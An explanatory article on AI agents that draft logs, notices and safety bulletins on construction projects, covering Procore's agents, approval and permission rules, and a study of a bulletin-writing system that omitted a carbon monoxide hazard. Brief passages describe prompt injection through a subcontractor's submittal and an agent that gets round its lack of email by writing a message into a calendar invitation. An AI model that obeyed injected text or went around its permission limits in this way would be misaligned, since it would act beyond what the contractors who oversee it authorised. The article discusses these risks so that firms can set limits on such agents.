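# AI agents that keep records and draft contracts on construction and logistics projects

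## What project records are and what an agent can do to them

A construction project generates many records: drawings, questions about the drawings, daily accounts of the work, safety inspections, contract changes and payment requests. Freight and customs firms keep similar records for their shipments. In the past few years, software companies and researchers have built AI agents that prepare some of this paperwork. An agent is a large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that pursues a task over several steps by calling other software as well as writing answers. Some agents only prepare documents for a person to check. Others can change the project's official records or send documents to another firm, so their mistakes are more harmful and harder to undo.

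Most construction firms have not got past an early AI pilot. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents in Construction* (Samsami, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 2,200 professionals in which about 45 percent of firms reported no use of AI and about 34 percent were in an early pilot.

### Who writes what

The owner commissions and pays for the project. The designer, an architect or engineer, draws it and writes the specifications, which set the materials and the standard of work. The contractor builds it and hires subcontractors for trades such as concrete or wiring. A safety manager, usually on the contractor's staff, inspects the site and briefs the crews. Most of these parties have a contract with only one or two of the others. According to AIA Contract Documents' *Summary* of A201, a standard set of general conditions for American building contracts, the chain of contracts runs through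 several tiers of subcontractors, and agreements written in isolation would leave gaps and overlaps in who is responsible for what. So the parties deal with each other through a fairly fixed set of documents.

A request for information (RFI) is a formal question from the contractor about something missing or contradictory in the design. Penn State's *Information Management*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives seven calendar days as a typical time for the designer's answer. Under the Los Angeles Bureau of Engineering's *Request for Information* (2018), a subcontractor gives its question to the contractor, who submits it to the construction manager. The construction manager can pass it to an engineer or designer for a signed answer. An RFI cannot change the design, so if the answer calls for a change, the city must issue a change order.

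A change order is a written agreement that alters the work, the price or the completion date. It becomes binding once the owner, contractor and architect have all signed it, according to AIA Contract Documents' *What is a Construction Change Order and How Do You Use It?*. It is then part of the contract, under the A201 clauses that Hanahan (2026), a construction lawyer, reproduces in lecture slides.

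A submittal is an item that the contractor must send to the designer or owner for review against the specification. Penn State's examples include a carpet data sheet and a marble sample. A pay application is the contractor's periodic request for payment for completed work. The contractor must include lien waivers with it, according to a JD Supra note on the 2017 A201. A firm that signs a lien waiver gives up its right to claim against the property for the sum in question.

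All this rests on two running records, the daily log and the safety log. The daily log is the dated account of weather, labour, progress and incidents on site. Procore's *What is a daily log?* explains that the superintendent, who runs the site for the contractor, keeps it, and that owners often want to read it (Procore sells construction software, which now includes agents). A safety log is any running record of inspections, briefings, hazards or injuries. JMU's *Daily Excavation Inspection Log*, a one-page form from James Madison University, is a simple example. It records the name of the "competent person" inspecting the dig and, for each visit, the time, the weather, whether conditions are acceptable or hazardous, and the corrective action. Rain that stops a concrete pour can also weaken the side of a trench, so the same rain may belong in both logs.

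### Why the records matter later

Everyone on site knows when it rains, but a year later the contractor and the owner may disagree about how much it rained and whether the rain delayed any work.

*Fortec Constructors v. United States* (1985), a United States Claims Court case, shows how closely a court can read such entries. Fortec built an aircraft maintenance facility at an Air Force base in Georgia and finished late. The government charged it $135 for each day of delay, and Fortec asked for 57 more calendar days for bad weather. Each side had kept its own daily reports of rainfall and its effect on the work. Some witnesses said the parties had not always filled these in daily, but the judge treated them as the most reliable documents he had and went through them month by month. Fortec claimed five days for October 1978, but both sets of reports showed a quarter of an inch of rain, against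 a normal two inches, and the court allowed none. Fortec claimed twelve and a half days for January 1979. The contract's weather chart implied six days of weather delay in a normal January and the reports showed seven, so the court allowed one, the only day it added to the two the government had already granted.

Two features of the case are relevant to any software that writes logs. First, the contractor could get extra time for rain only if the rain was unusual for the month and delayed the work. Second, the two sides' records could differ widely. For February, the contractor recorded 2.0 inches of rain and the government recorded 4.05, a difference that was harmless only because both figures were below the monthly average.

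A contractor can also win a claim with good daily logs. In a 2015 decision on work at Hickam Air Force Base in Hawaii, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over US military contracts, found for the contractor on critical delays and relied heavily on its daily logs. The board called such logs "the most reliable evidence of what actually happened during construction". According to a commentary on the decision at JD Supra, boards and courts trust daily reports more than documents written after the fact because people usually write the reports well before anyone expects a claim. Bradley's *Recent Decision Underscores the Importance of Keeping Detailed and Accurate Daily Logs* (2016), a law firm's note on the same case, warns that logs must be factual and not slanted towards a claim if anyone is to rely on them.

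Owners keep records for the same reasons, and to show that inspectors did their job. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) treats its Daily Work Report as the official record of what happens on a site. It must cover tests, inspections and the contractor's compliance with the specifications. Someone with direct knowledge of an event must provide the information by the third day after the event, and only authorized staff may enter it. An agent has no direct knowledge of anything on site, so under a rule like this it can at most pass on what a witness reported.

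Investigators also use project records after an accident. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined the 2021 collapse of Champlain Towers South, an apartment building in Florida, it drew on photographs, eyewitness reports and maintenance records. By Samsami's account, people had recorded cracks in the first-floor slab months and years earlier, but no reliable process ensured that those observations led to a repair in time. Samsami cites this as a reason to use agents. It is at least a reason to have someone read the records, but nothing in the case shows that software would have connected the warnings.

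### From a field note to a draft

In construction, the word "agent" covers several different kinds of system. Samsami distinguishes between cameras with image-recognition software, which can spot a worker without a hard hat and raise an alert, robots that lay bricks or fly surveys, and agents built on language models, which act only within software. Only the language-model agents are relevant to project records.

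An agent can take actions, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, told NIST in a written submission that agents are systems that can determine what actions to take and then take them. Manipulating an agent therefore results in a bad action rather than just a bad answer. Agents also differ from ordinary automation, which follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, because they choose each step based on the result of the last. Brelih, Robnik Šikonja and Klinc (2025), in *The Role of AI Agents in Construction Project Management*, argue that many construction tasks do not need that flexibility. For example, a script can copy the weather into a form every evening.

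Suppose a concrete foreman texts "rain stopped the concrete pour at 2 pm" to the site office. The language model receives the message with its standing instructions and a list of tools that describes what each one does and what information it needs. The foreman didn't say which pour stopped, how much concrete was already in place, or whether work resumed.

Some answers are in the project's own documents. In retrieval, a search program fetches passages from a document store and adds them to the model's input, which might then include yesterday's log, the specification for concrete in wet weather and the contract's delay clause. Other answers need a tool call, which is a request to another program in a fixed format. The model writes the request (for example, for hourly rainfall at this project on this date), and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the input as text. The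 model then produces either another call or a finished piece of work, repeating this cycle until the task ends or the software stops it.

At each step, the agent can only be as accurate as the project's files. *Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations* (Ersoz, McHenry and colleagues, 2026), a review of 69 studies, found that general-purpose models invent content about a project when they aren't given its data. Supplying that data is not simple. The reviewers judge that firms update schedules irregularly, and that contracts, minutes and site reports are hard for software to search precisely. If an agent looks up a concrete pour in last month's schedule, it may attach the foreman's note about that pour to the wrong slab.

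If the lookups go well, the agent drafts a log entry with the slab, the time the pour stopped, the hourly rainfall and the crew on site. Nobody has reported how much concrete went in, so the agent marks a gap there for the superintendent. It should not fill the gap with a plausible statement the foreman never made, such as "the crew left for the day." The entry should have a separate line for the effect on the work, since Holland & Hart, a law firm, complains that daily logs too often cover only the weather, the crews and the work performed.

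The rain may also call for a second document, a notice to the owner. Holland & Hart note that most construction contracts require the contractor to notify the owner, by a set deadline, of anything likely to add time or cost. To judge whether this rain qualifies, the agent would have to check whether the pour lies on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. Under a contract like Fortec's, it would also have to count the weather days so far that month and compare them with the chart. Here an agent has an advantage over a script, because what it should do next depends on what it finds. Brelih and colleagues would keep an engineer in charge at this point, and the agent could offer options but not decide.

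### Four levels of action

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 summary of a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts an agent's tools by permission and by risk, among other ways. Permission is whether the tool can only read, can write within limits, or can write freely. Risk includes whether anyone can reverse the action and whether its effects linger. For a project file, these distinctions suggest four levels of action: reading, drafting, changing the system of record, and committing the firm. The system of record is the database or document store that a firm treats as the official account of the project. NIST's scheme has no separate category for committing the firm, but a contractor needs one because the tool call that saves a log entry and the tool call that emails the owner can look almost identical to a programmer.

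An agent reads when it looks up the schedule, the rainfall and the delay clause. Reading leaves nothing in the file to undo, but it still carries risks. If the agent passes confidential prices to an outside service while reading, nobody can retrieve them. Text that the agent reads can also influence what it does next. Ersoz and colleagues list prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model inside content it will process, among the known threats. A subcontractor's submittal could contain such instructions.

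When drafting, the agent prepares the log entry and perhaps the notice, but neither takes effect until it passes an approval step, where a named person must accept, change or reject it. If the draft wrongly puts the stoppage at noon, the superintendent can correct the time or delete the draft. This protection depends on how carefully the superintendent reads. Someone who accepts forty drafts a week without checking them is, in practice, letting the agent write in the official log.

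Changing the system of record means that the agent itself saves the entry. Other people then act on it without asking the foreman. The scheduler moves the next pour, and the accounts department works out the pay application. If the software keeps earlier versions, the old text is easy to restore, but its standing as evidence is not, because boards and courts put less trust in a correction made weeks later, perhaps with a claim already in view. Responsibility is also unclear, since none of the studies that Ersoz and colleagues reviewed addresses who is liable when an agent modifies a project's model, schedule or register.

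An agent commits the firm when it takes an action that has legal, financial or safety effect. In this example, the action is sending the owner a delay notice in the contractor's name. In other cases it could be making a payment or reporting to a regulator. The contractor cannot unsend the notice. It can withdraw the notice in a second letter, but the owner then has both letters, including the contractor's statement that it was wrong about its own site. Preventing the agent from sending notices does not remove the danger entirely, because a notice left in a drafts folder past its deadline can be just as hard to repair.

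Whether changing a record commits the firm also varies from project to project. On many public contracts the contractor gives its daily reports to the owner, and Bradley notes that in some cases those reports may themselves count as notice. On such a job, an agent that saves "rain stopped the concrete pour at 2 pm" in the shared log may have notified the owner of a delay, even if nobody intended it to. Before a firm lets an agent write to a record, it therefore needs to know who receives the record as well as which database holds it.

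The list of tools fixes an agent's level. If the list contains a tool that saves drafts and none that publishes them, the agent should stop at drafting regardless of its instructions. Ersoz and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the tool definitions decides what an agent may do to the project record, and that no current job description in the industry assigns anyone that authority. Even a short list can leave the agent a way around its limits. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent with no access to email finds that it can relay a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The agent is pursuing the user's goal with permissions the user granted, without any attack or malfunction. A contractor that gives its agent a shared project calendar but no email may find that the agent has put a delay notice in the invitation to a site meeting.

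## Procore's agents on live construction projects

In September 2025, Procore's agents could add items to a project's records but could not change existing ones. By late May 2026, they could also edit records and had access to more kinds, including invoices and payment applications. Procore says that a person must still approve what an agent does, but it has published only some of the details that determine how much protection this gives.

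### From Agent Builder to a library of twenty

Procore's 2025 product was Agent Builder, which let customers make their own agents without writing code. It entered open beta, a public trial, on 23 September, according to Procore's release notes, *Agent Builder* (2025). Users named an agent, picked its actions from a fixed list, wrote its instructions and ran it in Assist, Procore's chat panel. Procore also supplied its own agents, which drafted requests for information (RFIs), extracted data from invoices, summarised budgets and looked for hazards in site photos.

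In early 2026 Procore bought Datagrid, whose software searches drawings, specifications and photos together and lets agents act on the results. *Procore Launches AI Agents Following Datagrid Integration*, an article in the trade magazine ENR, reports that Thiago da Costa, Datagrid's co-founder and now Procore's senior vice-president of AI and data, said such integrations generally take a year. Procore finished this one in a few months and launched five agents on 21 May 2026. ENR wrote that contractors now had access to them, but according to Procore's press release the embedded product was in private beta, so only selected customers had it at that point.

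Procore put its agents on general sale in the summer, in three packages, according to an announcement dated 27 July in CIMdata's *Procore Introduces Digital Coworker Packages, Expands AI Agent Library, and Previews Skills* (2026). The Starter Pack has the five agents from May, the next package has 20, and the top one adds tools for building custom agents. Procore's often-repeated figure of three million projects covers every project that has run on its platform, and the company doesn't say in its announcements how many of them use agents.

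### What five of the agents do

Procore describes each agent in a sentence or two and publishes little about their internal steps. Going by those descriptions, none of these five agents commits the firm to anything on its own, but two of them write in documents that other people already use.

| Agent | Input | Output | Level of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Log | Photos, emails and voice notes | A draft log for a person to finalise | Drafting |
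| Submittal Review | A new submittal and the specifications | A summary and a list of discrepancies in the submittal record | Adding to the system of record |
| RFI | An RFI and related project documents | Suggested edits and attachments | Drafting, until someone sends the RFI |
| Contract Review | Contracts, drawings and specifications | Comments inside those documents | Adding to the system of record |
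| Site Safety | Photos, videos and drawings | A list of hazards | Drafting |

Procore's agents can start work when a project event occurs, such as the arrival of a submittal, under rules the customer sets. Suppose a subcontractor submits a data sheet for a fire door rated at 60 minutes, but the specification calls for 90. The submittal agent has to find the specification's passages on doors, compare them with the data sheet and write a summary that flags the rating. Procore says its agents' responses cite the source documents, so the reviewer can open the passage and check. But if the agent has found the wrong passage, or a drawing sets a stricter rating for that one door, the summary may flag nothing, and the reviewer must decide whether to read the data sheet anyway.

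The earlier version of the daily log agent asked subcontractors for information and turned their replies into a record of labour on site, for someone to review. The 2026 version assembles a draft from photos, emails and voice notes. A voice note from the concrete foreman is as good a source as his text message. But an email may come from someone in an office who is already arguing about a delay, and a photo of an idle pump doesn't show why it is idle. To meet a direct-knowledge rule like TxDOT's, the superintendent would have to know which of these sources each sentence came from.

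The only reported trial of the RFI agent comes from Procore's press release, in which Gary Daly, a senior project manager at Bernard's, said his team tested it on a real discrepancy between drawings and specifications. The agent identified the issue, recommended an RFI and suggested questions for the design team. This is encouraging, although the team seems to have known about the discrepancy beforehand. Finding an unnoticed conflict is harder, and nobody has reported how often the agent does so.

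The contract agent looks for conflicts and, according to ENR, for language that could expose a contractor to liability. It puts its comments directly in the contract. An owner who can open the same file may see which clauses worry the contractor, so the contractor needs to check the file's permissions before running the agent.

Procore added the Site Safety Agent in July. By Procore's description, its predecessor went further, writing a safety observation with photo evidence and assigning the corrective action to a team member. Procore mentions human review when describing the earlier daily log and invoice agents but not this one, though its general rule on confirmation may have covered it. A saved observation also matters legally if someone is later hurt, because it shows that the firm already had a picture of the hazard, such as a missing guardrail.

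### Which actions need approval

An agent built with Procore's Agent Builder asked the user for missing details and then for confirmation before creating or sending anything, according to *What actions are available in Agent Builder?*. It could not modify or delete existing items, a limit that Procore's *About Agent Builder* still listed in April 2026. It could, however, add a new log entry that contradicted an old one.

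Datagrid, by contrast, "does not perform autonomous actions", according to Procore's support site. On paper, it can create and modify items only by staging a draft, which a person must review and approve before any data changes in Procore. An agent may even be able to stage a deletion for approval, if the user has the necessary permissions in both systems.

Before the May launch, Procore listed eight tools in which its AI could create or update items, including the daily log, RFIs, submittals, inspections and change events. On 22 May it added more, including incidents, correspondence, direct costs, invoices and payment applications, according to its release notes *May 2026* (2026). These records bear more directly on payments and legal duties. For example, a contractor that approves and submits a faulty payment application asks the owner for the wrong sum.

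The same update made approval quicker by filling in more fields from the project's context, which Procore says reduces manual cleanup. This is convenient when the context is right, but a superintendent who would have had to ask somebody about an empty box for the volume of concrete may not ask if the software has already entered a number. Procore's rule doesn't establish whether people catch a wrong number at an approval step, which would have to be tested in experiments.

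Procore's launch announcement is less precise than its support site about human approval. In it, da Costa describes systems that decide what needs doing and "take action directly within the platform", while the company promises human consent before actions are final. These statements can both be true if the agent does everything except give the final approval. But if a change order triggers an agent at two in the morning, Procore doesn't specify whether the agent holds its draft until someone arrives or treats the customer's rule as advance consent. Its May release notes refer to "workflows requiring manual approval", which suggests that some workflows don't require it, although the phrase could just mean ordinary approval chains such as those for invoices.

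### Whose permissions, and what remains afterwards

An agent has the same permissions as the person who runs it. Procore gives the example of a user who isn't allowed to create safety observations. An agent can't create one on that user's behalf, no matter who built the agent. This keeps people from using an agent to open files that they couldn't open themselves. The rule restricts the agent much less when the user has broad permissions, as a project executive or an administrator usually does, because the agent can then stage a change to almost anything. Procore's published rule also doesn't cover agents started by an event, where the relevant permissions might be those of whoever wrote the trigger or whoever uploaded the document.

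Sharing agents raises a similar problem. According to Releasebot's *Procore Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Procore's notices, users of the separate Datagrid app have been able to add agents to group channels, where everyone sees the answers, since 4 November 2026. If a manager who is allowed to see subcontract prices asks about them in a channel, the answer could reach people who aren't. The notice doesn't mention a safeguard against this, though one may exist.

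An agent's instructions can also lose their effect without anyone editing them. In October, Procore offered customers a trial of a new reasoning engine, Magpie 3.0. When a company's administrator joins the trial, agents on the previous engine switch over, and the text in their "Planning Strategy" setting stops applying. Procore tells customers to move any instructions the agent must follow into another field. A contractor that had written "never propose a due date without asking the project manager" in the old field would have to remember it was there and move it. Procore suggests starting with one project.

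Procore's Control Tower shows administrators how much AI each agent, project and team member uses, and the credits each consumes. A dataset that Procore added in December 2025 shows who uses which agent. Both help with managing costs and adoption. As Procore describes them, neither would show a court what the agent drafted on a given evening and what the superintendent changed before accepting it. For Assist and Agent Builder, Microsoft, which supplies the language model, keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Disputes over weather delays tend to start much later than that. Procore may keep a longer record of its own, but a contractor should find out before it needs one. In Mondaq's *AI & Digital Tools On Construction Projects* (2026), lawyers advise settling human review, version control and retention for any log that AI helps to write.

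Procore warns in its guidelines that output may contain errors and omissions. It holds the customer responsible for deciding whether the output is fit for a given use and for any action that follows.

### Seven days to ten minutes

The most striking performance claim for these agents concerns Haskell, a contractor that Procore calls an early adopter. Procore states in its summer announcement that Haskell "reduced submittal reviews from seven days to just 10 minutes". Hamzah Shanbari, Haskell's director of innovation, speaks in the same announcement about faster decisions and less effort spent looking for information, but gives no times. Haskell also helps inform the product's development, so it isn't a neutral source.

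Procore doesn't explain what it or Haskell timed. The seven days probably run from a submittal's arrival to the end of its review, including time spent waiting in a queue, while the ten minutes are probably how long the agent takes to produce its review.

Figures from another early adopter support this reading. Jacob Freitas, a project executive at Level 10 Construction, said in Procore's May press release that his team used an agent to run ten submittal reviews in an hour and saved 12 hours of work. That is six minutes a review, close to Haskell's ten, and a saving of 72 minutes on each, so a review by hand seems to have taken his team a little over an hour. If Haskell's submittals are roughly similar, the agent replaces about an hour of reading, and most of the seven days was waiting. An agent shortens the waiting only if the person who must approve its review reads it promptly.

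An hour saved on each of several hundred submittals would still be worth having. Whether Haskell got that depends on numbers that Procore leaves out:

- how many submittals the figure covers, and of what kinds
- how many discrepancies the agent missed
- how many it flagged wrongly
- how long a person spent checking its work

Freitas adds that his agent caught critical errors on one project and helped avoid a week of potential delays. This doesn't show how many errors the agent missed. A contractor could estimate that by running the agent on a few hundred of its own closed submittals with known discrepancies, without showing it the outcomes, and counting the discrepancies it misses. Researchers have tested agents in roughly this way on construction finance tasks, but Procore cites no such test for its submittal agent.

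### Scout and BuildOps

Sitetracker, a New Jersey software company, sells to infrastructure owners as well as contractors. Its Scout product compares leases, processes invoices, reports deficiencies, prepares the plan of the day and assesses contractors' performance. T&D World, a trade publication for the power industry, describes Scout as autonomous and mentions a secure environment. It does not mention approval steps or specify whose permissions the agents use.

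An owner's agent could end up assessing a contractor partly on daily logs that the contractor's own agent drafted. In the Fortec case the judge could check one side's rainfall reports against the other's, but if both sides' agents work from the same file, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

BuildOps makes software for commercial contractors who install and service equipment, so it competes with Procore for only part of the market. Its three agents, announced in November 2026, look for work that nobody has quoted, follow up on stalled jobs and prepare invoices. BuildOps (2026) requires a person to approve anything an agent writes before it reaches a customer, which takes one click. It also promises to store every sent message word for word and to record a reason whenever someone declines a suggestion.

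This is only a vendor's description too, but the promised records are more useful for oversight than counts of credits. A firm could use them to work out how often its staff reject suggestions. If staff almost never do, either the drafts are excellent or people have stopped reading them.

### How many firms use agents

Surveys of AI use in construction differ so widely in their results that they can't be measuring the same thing. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reported a survey by the software company Bluebeam in which only 27 percent of 1,000 architects, engineers and builders around the world used AI in their operations. The Association for Project Management put the figure at 75 percent among project professionals in construction, up from 15 percent two years earlier, according to The Construction Index's *AI uptake in construction projects surges to 75%*. The law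 firm Jones Walker put it at 100 percent among 125 American construction executives, according to Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls*, but that figure includes companies that are only "exploring" AI.

The closest figure for agent use comes from PlanRadar, another software vendor. One in five of the 2,330 construction professionals it surveyed had built AI into their work through automated workflows or agents, according to Khaleej Times' *AI in construction* (2026). The share using agents alone is probably lower, since an automated workflow may be a fixed script with one AI step. PlanRadar also scored people's confidence in AI from −100 to +100. The average was +43 for tasks where AI prepares work or gives advice, such as building the case in a delay dispute, and +20 for tasks where AI makes the decision, such as signing off a repair. Procore's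 agents mostly do drafting, which belongs to the first group.

Loria (2026), in *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs*, reports that more than two-thirds of North American respondents to a survey by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group had invested at least $250,000 in AI over two years, and 37 percent had invested $1 million or more. Only 15 percent said they had fully integrated the technology. The effects on staff were mostly changes of role. Among respondents, 46 percent had changed team structures and 38 percent had retrained employees, while 18 percent had added headcount in some areas and 11 percent had cut it because of AI.

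The same survey found construction behind other industries on policies for human oversight. Other surveys suggest a large gap between the use of AI and the rules for it. In Grant Thornton's *Construction & real estate insights* (2026), 79 percent of boards had approved AI investments and 40 percent had set governance policies. In the Jones Walker survey, 47 percent of companies had a written policy on AI use, 25 percent gave regular, structured training, and 7 percent routinely put AI terms in their project or vendor contracts. Jones Walker is a law firm with an AI practice, so it has an interest in finding that its clients need more policies and contract terms.

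Sixty-two percent of the survey's respondents said that employees had used AI without authorization on project, owner or company information in the past year. If a superintendent pastes the day's notes into a private chatbot and copies the answer into the log, Procore's permissions and approval steps for agents don't apply, and the entry looks as though he wrote it himself.

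## An experiment in writing daily safety bulletins

LM-DSB is an experimental system that writes a crew's daily safety briefing. It has no customers, but unlike Procore's agents, which are already in commercial use, it has been tested in published research. Professionals who read its bulletins rated them fairly well, although one bulletin left out a potentially fatal hazard.

*LM-DSB* (Zhao, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing daily safety bulletins. The system is a joint project of the University of Washington, the University of Alberta and PCL, a Canadian contractor. The bulletins, which some sites call toolbox talks, cover the hazards of the day's work, the rules that apply and the precautions the crew should take. Zhao and colleagues say that preparing them by hand takes two to three hours a day and that the quality varies from site to site. They also cite a 2016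 study in which a quarter of crews never planned before a task; even a mediocre bulletin could be an improvement for those crews.

### Four agents and 37 documents

LM-DSB's design follows job hazard analysis, an established method in construction safety. A safety manager breaks a job into tasks, identifies the hazards of each task, and chooses measures against them. In trench work, for example, climbing into the trench is one task, bad air is one of its hazards, and testing the air first is one of the measures.

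In LM-DSB, a planner agent breaks down the work, a researcher agent looks up hazards and rules, and a writer agent produces the finished guidance. A supervisor agent passes work between them. All four use the same small language model, Llama 3-8B, with different instructions. The model has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and runs on a PC with a consumer graphics card, so a contractor can keep its documents on its own machines.

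A user starts a bulletin with a one-sentence request that names a topic, such as crane operations. The planner receives the topic along with the weather and project information. It drafts the bulletin's 11 standard sections and writes a list of questions for the researcher, which looks for answers in 37 safety documents from one large contractor. Software has already cut these documents into overlapping passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the researcher's query the same way and returns the three closest passages if they are similar enough. The writer then merges the planner's draft with the researcher's findings, and the bulletin links to the source documents.

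The planner writes its questions before the researcher searches, so if the planner doesn't ask about heaters, the search is unlikely to return a passage about them. The planner also outlines the bulletin section by section rather than listing the crew's tasks. A job hazard analysis requires someone to ask what could go wrong at each task, but nothing in LM-DSB's published design requires that question.

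Three policy manuals contain about 97 percent of the words in the documents. The 23 procedures for specific activities contain 989 words altogether, or about 43 each, so most of what the researcher can find is general policy.

### Scores against an expert's text

Zhao and colleagues compared four versions of the system on three scenarios: crane work in extreme cold, trenching combined with confined-space entry, and controlling hazardous energy around machinery and compressed gas. For each scenario, experts wrote a reference bulletin of 515 to 620 words. Some versions used fine-tuning (further training) on questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote from the contractor's documents.

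| Version | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Several agents | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | No | No | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned model | No | Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Single agent with retrieval | Yes | No | No | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| LM-DSB | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.66 | 0.41 |

ROUGE-1 measures word overlap by combining the share of generated words that occur in the expert's text with the share of the expert's words that occur in the generated text. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and a perfect score on either is 1. Retrieval had the clearest effect, raising the ROUGE-2 score from 0.08 to 0.38.

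Much of LM-DSB's lead over the single agent comes from writing longer bulletins, which covered more of the expert's text. On average, its bulletins were 1.01 times as long as the expert's, while the single agent's were only 0.39 times as long. At that length, the single agent's ROUGE-1 score couldn't exceed about 0.56 even if every word matched. By a rough calculation from the averages, 86 percent of the single agent's words matched the expert's text, compared with 65 percent of LM-DSB's.

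The comparison also doesn't show why LM-DSB wrote more. LM-DSB uses several agents and a fine-tuned model, while the single agent has neither, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate the two effects. They mainly credit the division of work between agents. That is plausible, because the planner has 11 sections to fill, and fine-tuning without retrieval slightly lowered every score. But they didn't test several agents without fine-tuning, or a fine-tuned single agent with retrieval. It would also be useful to test a single agent whose instructions list the same 11 sections, since that system would be much simpler to run.

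None of these scores measures safety. If a 600-word bulletin copied the expert's text exactly but dropped a 15-word warning to test the air, its ROUGE-1 score would still be about 0.99. Dropping the word "not" from "do not enter until someone has tested the air" would lower the score even less. A bulletin that gave every warning in different words would score far lower than either.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 3,000 hazard assessments from the car industry, rejects word matching for this reason. It uses another language model to compare the meaning of each answer with an expert's. On a sample of 180 answers, that model's scores closely followed those of certified safety engineers. This method is better, but it can reveal a missing hazard only if the expert thought of it.

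### Ratings by forty professionals

Zhao and colleagues also asked 40 construction management professionals to read LM-DSB's three bulletins and rate them from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.20 for regulatory compliance, 4.10 for factual accuracy, 3.98 for completeness and 3.77 for how easy the bulletins were to understand and use. The rating for actionability, roughly whether workers would know what to do, was lowest, at 3.50.

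The reason may be that the bulletins lack specifics. The crane bulletin calls for reducing the crane's rated load in the cold if the manufacturer gives no cold-weather rating, but doesn't specify by how much. The hazardous energy bulletin recommends inspecting gas cylinders "regularly", without an interval.

The professionals saw only bulletins that the system wrote. Without ratings of the experts' bulletins, it's hard to know whether 3.98 for completeness is good. One of the three bulletins they read was the trench bulletin that left out a hazard. Some of them may have noticed the omission and lowered their completeness score, which covered all three bulletins. But people reading a finished text mostly judge what is in it, and they need their own list of hazards to judge what is missing. These readers had never seen the sites. A more informative test would give the professionals the site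 conditions first, ask them to list the hazards, and only then show them the bulletin.

### The heater in the trench

The trench scenario is set in Edmonton, in western Canada, at about −25°C, cold enough that a crew may well bring in a diesel heater. The heater gives off carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no colour or smell, which can build up in a trench because little air moves through it. Zhao and colleagues report that LM-DSB had documents on trenching, cold weather and diesel heating but failed to connect them, so it gave no warning of the gas.

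They print the site-specific part of the bulletin, which covers shoring, supervision, confined spaces, entering trenches below −25°C, and communication. For both confined spaces and extreme cold, the precautions are to check that equipment works, wear appropriate protective equipment and follow established procedures. It doesn't mention heaters, ventilation or testing the air. A crew could follow all of it and still breathe carbon monoxide, because a diesel heater in good working order produces the gas and ordinary protective equipment doesn't stop it.

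Zhao and colleagues attribute the omission to the limited reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter model. They may be right, but there are two other possible causes. By their description, the system received a topic and looked up the weather, so unless someone mentioned a heater, it would have had to infer that a crew at −25°C would use one. A safety manager can infer this too, or check on site. The search may also have caused the omission, because it returns only the three closest passages, and the writer agent may never have received one about heaters.

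The cause matters because a stronger model might fix weak reasoning, but it can't use a fact that nobody gave it. Zhao and colleagues could have looked for the cause by running a larger model in the same system, with and without a mention of the heater, but they tested only one small model.

### From a draft to a crew

Suppose the safety manager opens this bulletin at 6:30 a.m. It is the right length, has a section for every topic, refers to Alberta's safety code and links to the company's own documents. The manager can follow each link to confirm that the bulletin matches its source, but this won't reveal a missing warning. At seven the manager reads the bulletin to the crew, and it goes into the safety log. The agent has only drafted a document, which is the second-lowest of the four levels of action, but within half an hour workers are relying on it as they climb into a trench.

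The single agent's draft would have been a little over 200 words long. It was a worse bulletin, but it was obviously unfinished, and the manager would probably have added to it. A full-length draft gives the manager less reason to think about what else might go wrong, so the extra length could make an omission more likely to reach the crew.

Checking for omissions is slow. According to *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025), the only way to do it so far is to compare the model's output with the source material by hand. Even that might not be enough in the trench case, because each document could be correct on its own subject while the danger comes from how those subjects combine on the site. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), on medical devices, recommends treating generated hazards as candidates, each linked to evidence that an expert inspects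 before accepting the hazard. This protects against invented hazards better than against missing ones.

Nobody has yet tried LM-DSB on a working site. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with using only one organisation's documents and only English. They don't report how long it takes to produce or check a bulletin, so it isn't clear how much of the two to three hours a contractor would save. The saving will be smaller if checking includes a walk to the trench, though the walk may be more useful than the paperwork it replaces.

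Contractors are already using similar tools. The Swedish builder Skanska introduced its Safety Sidekick in 2025. Construction Dive's *How 3 builders are using AI for safety* reports that the tool draws on the company's safety manual and on rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Research for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, found more than 250 current and potential uses of AI that could affect health and safety, including tools that write risk assessments.

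### Whether stronger models close the gap

Llama 3-8B is an old and small model by 2026 standards. More recent systems do well at looking up rules. *A Generative AI-Based Construction Safety Assistant Using Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hou, Walavalkar and Xiao, 2026) describes an assistant that uses OSHA's construction standards to answer questions and cites the clauses. In an automated evaluation of 30 questions, it scored 0.99 out of 1 for factual accuracy. But a bulletin's author also has to work out which subjects matter that day, while someone asking about a rule has already chosen the subject.

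In *GPT Applications for Construction Safety*, Katooziani, Jeelani and Gheisari (2025) found the same divide when they tried GPT-4o, a much larger model than Llama 3-8B, on training, accident analysis, checklists and daily safety questions. Its answers were acceptable when they relied on regulations and evidence, but it was weaker at extrapolating from the information it had and at adapting to changing conditions, which is what the trench required.

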